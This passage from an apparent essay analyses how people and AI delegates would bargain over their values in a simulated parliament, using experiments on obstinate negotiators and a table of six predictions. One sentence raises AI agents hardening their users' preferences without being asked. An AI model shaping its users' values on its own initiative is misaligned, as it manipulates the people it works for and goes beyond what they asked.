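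However, each delegate also faces many opponents at once, which can weaken a tough bargainer. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central party in separate disputes with two opponents. Any of the three may be someone who never concedes, and everyone sees every concession. If a company gives way to one union, for example, the other learns that the company is willing to concede. The central party never does better than if the two disputes were unconnected, and does worse when its reputation for toughness lies between those of its opponents. The opponent with the weakest reputation can gain, especially if the central party's other dispute is larger. These effects arise because the parties are unsure who will never concede, so they would matter less in a parliament where delegates could see one another's values.

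Newberry and Ord expect a parliament to have more room for compromise when it decides more issues together. A delegate who cares intensely about one issue can concede on others to get its way, and one who refuses to concede on anything would miss those trades. Opening demands also had less effect in negotiations over several issues than in haggling over a single price.

Outside options strongly affect how people bargain. In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) had students in Norway and Denmark divide a sum of money that shrank by 10% after each round. In some versions of the game, a student had a 25% chance of facing a program that always demanded 70%. When students could not leave, 45% of them opened by demanding 70% themselves. When either side could leave with a third of the money, only 13% did. A demand for 70% leaves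 the other side with 30%, which is less than a third, so they have a reason to walk out instead of giving in.

Nobody can walk out of the simulated parliament, but against the ordinary rival, A's default of 70 protects her much as the students' outside option protected them, because she can refuse anything worse. Against the fanatic, the default is the outcome she is threatened with.

No single delegate has a veto. In experiments on group decisions, people who were hard to satisfy did well when the group needed everyone's consent, but risked being left out when a majority was enough. The imagined lottery falls between these cases because the others could pass a proposal without the fanatic's vote, but believe he could still win the draw. Yudkowsky's original version may also favour people with strong objections, since blocking something would take less agreement than approving it.

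In ordinary life, people often angrily refuse an insulting offer even when refusing leaves them worse off, and this restrains tough bargainers. In the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, students walked out more often than the theory predicts, which cancelled the savings from quicker agreements. A delegate that only compares offers with the outcome of no deal would accept an insulting offer if it was slightly better. It would refuse only if the person it represented cared enough about not rewarding greed.

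The threat of retaliation also restrains people in politics. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg points out that a narrow majority with little interest in persecuting a minority won't vote to do it if that would cause a civil war. But if a powerful AI enforced the decision, the minority could not fight back. People could still retaliate before anyone built the AI, for example by shunning a neighbour who seemed to be cultivating extreme values for gain, or by opposing the project.

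### Six predictions

The following predictions mostly concern how people would behave if they knew an AI was going to bargain over their values. Idealised delegates might behave differently, and the table shows where that affects confidence in a prediction.

| If | Then | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People describe their own values, and stronger claims seem to get more | Many will exaggerate | High | Their claims match what they say privately when nothing depends on it |
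| People see stubborn claimants gain, and have no good alternative to a deal | Others will copy the claims | Moderate | News of the gains does not increase the share of stubborn claims |
| Many people commit to incompatible claims | More talks will end without a compromise | High for people, low for delegates | Compromises stay equally common as commitments spread |
| People call more of their claims sacred | They will miss trades that both sides would have welcomed | Moderate | People with the same preferences do equally well whether or not they call them sacred |
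| People adopt a hard position publicly | Many will keep it after it stops helping them | Moderate | Most drop it soon after the rules stop rewarding it |
| Failing to agree exposes people to harm that others want | Those who want the harm will get better terms than those who are merely greedy | Moderate for delegates, low for people | In an experiment with a random dictator as the default, players who want others harmed do no better than greedy ones |

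The prediction that people will exaggerate has the strongest support, because they do it even when it can't help them. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) studied bargaining in which a large enough bonus for settling made honesty the best strategy, whatever the other side did. Bargainers persistently shaded their bids anyway, as when a buyer offers less than an item is worth to him. Many people also misreport under school-matching rules that never reward it, so a rule that never rewards exaggeration might reduce it without ending it.

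The evidence for imitation comes mainly from two experiments. Embrey and colleagues found that participants copied the demands of programmed players who never gave in, and the students in Norway and Denmark did the same. Without programmed players, only 11% of those students demanded more than two-thirds of the money, even when nobody could leave. Heggedal and colleagues think people copy obstinate bargainers mainly when they share a belief about what those bargainers demand. Public reports of which groups had gained by refusing to compromise could create such a belief about values. The prediction deserves only moderate confidence because taking on someone else's values is much harder than clicking to demand 70% of some money.

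If imitation spreads, more people will face opponents who are as committed as they are. In the example of two partners dividing 100, committing was no longer an advantage once more than 40% of people did it, but real bargainers may keep committing beyond that point. Heggedal and colleagues found that demands for more than two-thirds remained common in later games, although opponents routinely rejected them. They estimate that 10% to 13% of their student participants were truly obstinate and that, in the version with programmed players and no way to leave, about another third were imitating obstinacy.

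Delegates might avoid such standoffs if they knew one another's limits. Holding out is also riskier than they believe. They would vote as if a lottery would decide, but if they failed to compromise, the largest bloc would win, and a small group that had held out for better terms might get nothing.

The most direct evidence on sacred claims comes from the negotiation over four groves of trees. Writing about principles made those talks fail more often, but only when both sides had strong alternatives to a deal, so it is less certain that sacred claims would block agreement in a parliament that nobody can leave. The lower joint outcomes in negotiations over values also suggest that sacred claims make bargaining harder, as does the anger that cash offers can provoke. AI agents could make it harder still by hardening their users' preferences without being asked to.

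Backing down is hard partly because other people draw conclusions from it. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, a central party who concedes to one of her two opponents during the standoff concedes to the other at the same moment, because neither will still believe she is tough. Someone who has called five claims non-negotiable and gives up one will likewise struggle to convince others that the remaining four are non-negotiable. Political leaders who back down may also lose followers to a firmer rival.

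But people do retreat from hardline positions. Heggedal and colleagues found that half the students who opened by demanding more than two-thirds, and were still bargaining two rounds later, had by then lowered their demand to two-thirds or less. These games had no programmed players or outside options. Ian Paisley shared power with a former IRA commander after refusing for years. Retreating should be easier for a private person with no followers than for a leader, so a prediction about whole populations deserves less confidence than one about politicians.

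If delegates accept any deal better than their default, the arithmetic favors people who want others harmed. Real people often reject such deals, as many governments have when refusing demands from nuclear-armed states. People who negotiated for themselves under a random-dictator default might reject the fanatic's terms and risk the random draw instead.

### Where the inference is weakest

No study has observed people bargaining over lasting values through a powerful AI. The agents in Project Deal acted for real people, but they traded belongings worth about $20 each. The experiments on imitation were also short, and a student who demanded 70% in one game could ask for half in the next. Coming to hold a value because it would help in a bargain might take years, and could change what the person wanted from the bargain. These experiments can't show how many people would try this or succeed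 at it.

An AI might also give less weight to what people declare than to what they do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, some riskier than others, and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Each person later made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. It got 74% right from the person's earlier choices and 71% right from the written instructions alone. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as well as it did from the instructions.

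The three-point gap is small, and it came mostly from people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. Instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same choices worked about as well as the choices themselves. When people decided which method would represent them better, they did not do reliably better than a coin toss. When a person's instructions and choices conflicted, Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. How much a declaration matters may therefore depend on which model interprets it.

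If an AI learned people's values from their choices, declaring those values non-negotiable would achieve less. The predictions about exaggeration and sacred claims would be much weaker, since both assume that people describe their own values. People could respond by changing their choices too, but that is harder than making a false statement. A man who wanted an AI to believe that his land was sacred would have to turn down good offers for it, possibly for years. Ellis and Huang's study can't show how many people would do this, because the AI's choices could determine participants' bonuses, which gave them every reason to help it understand them.
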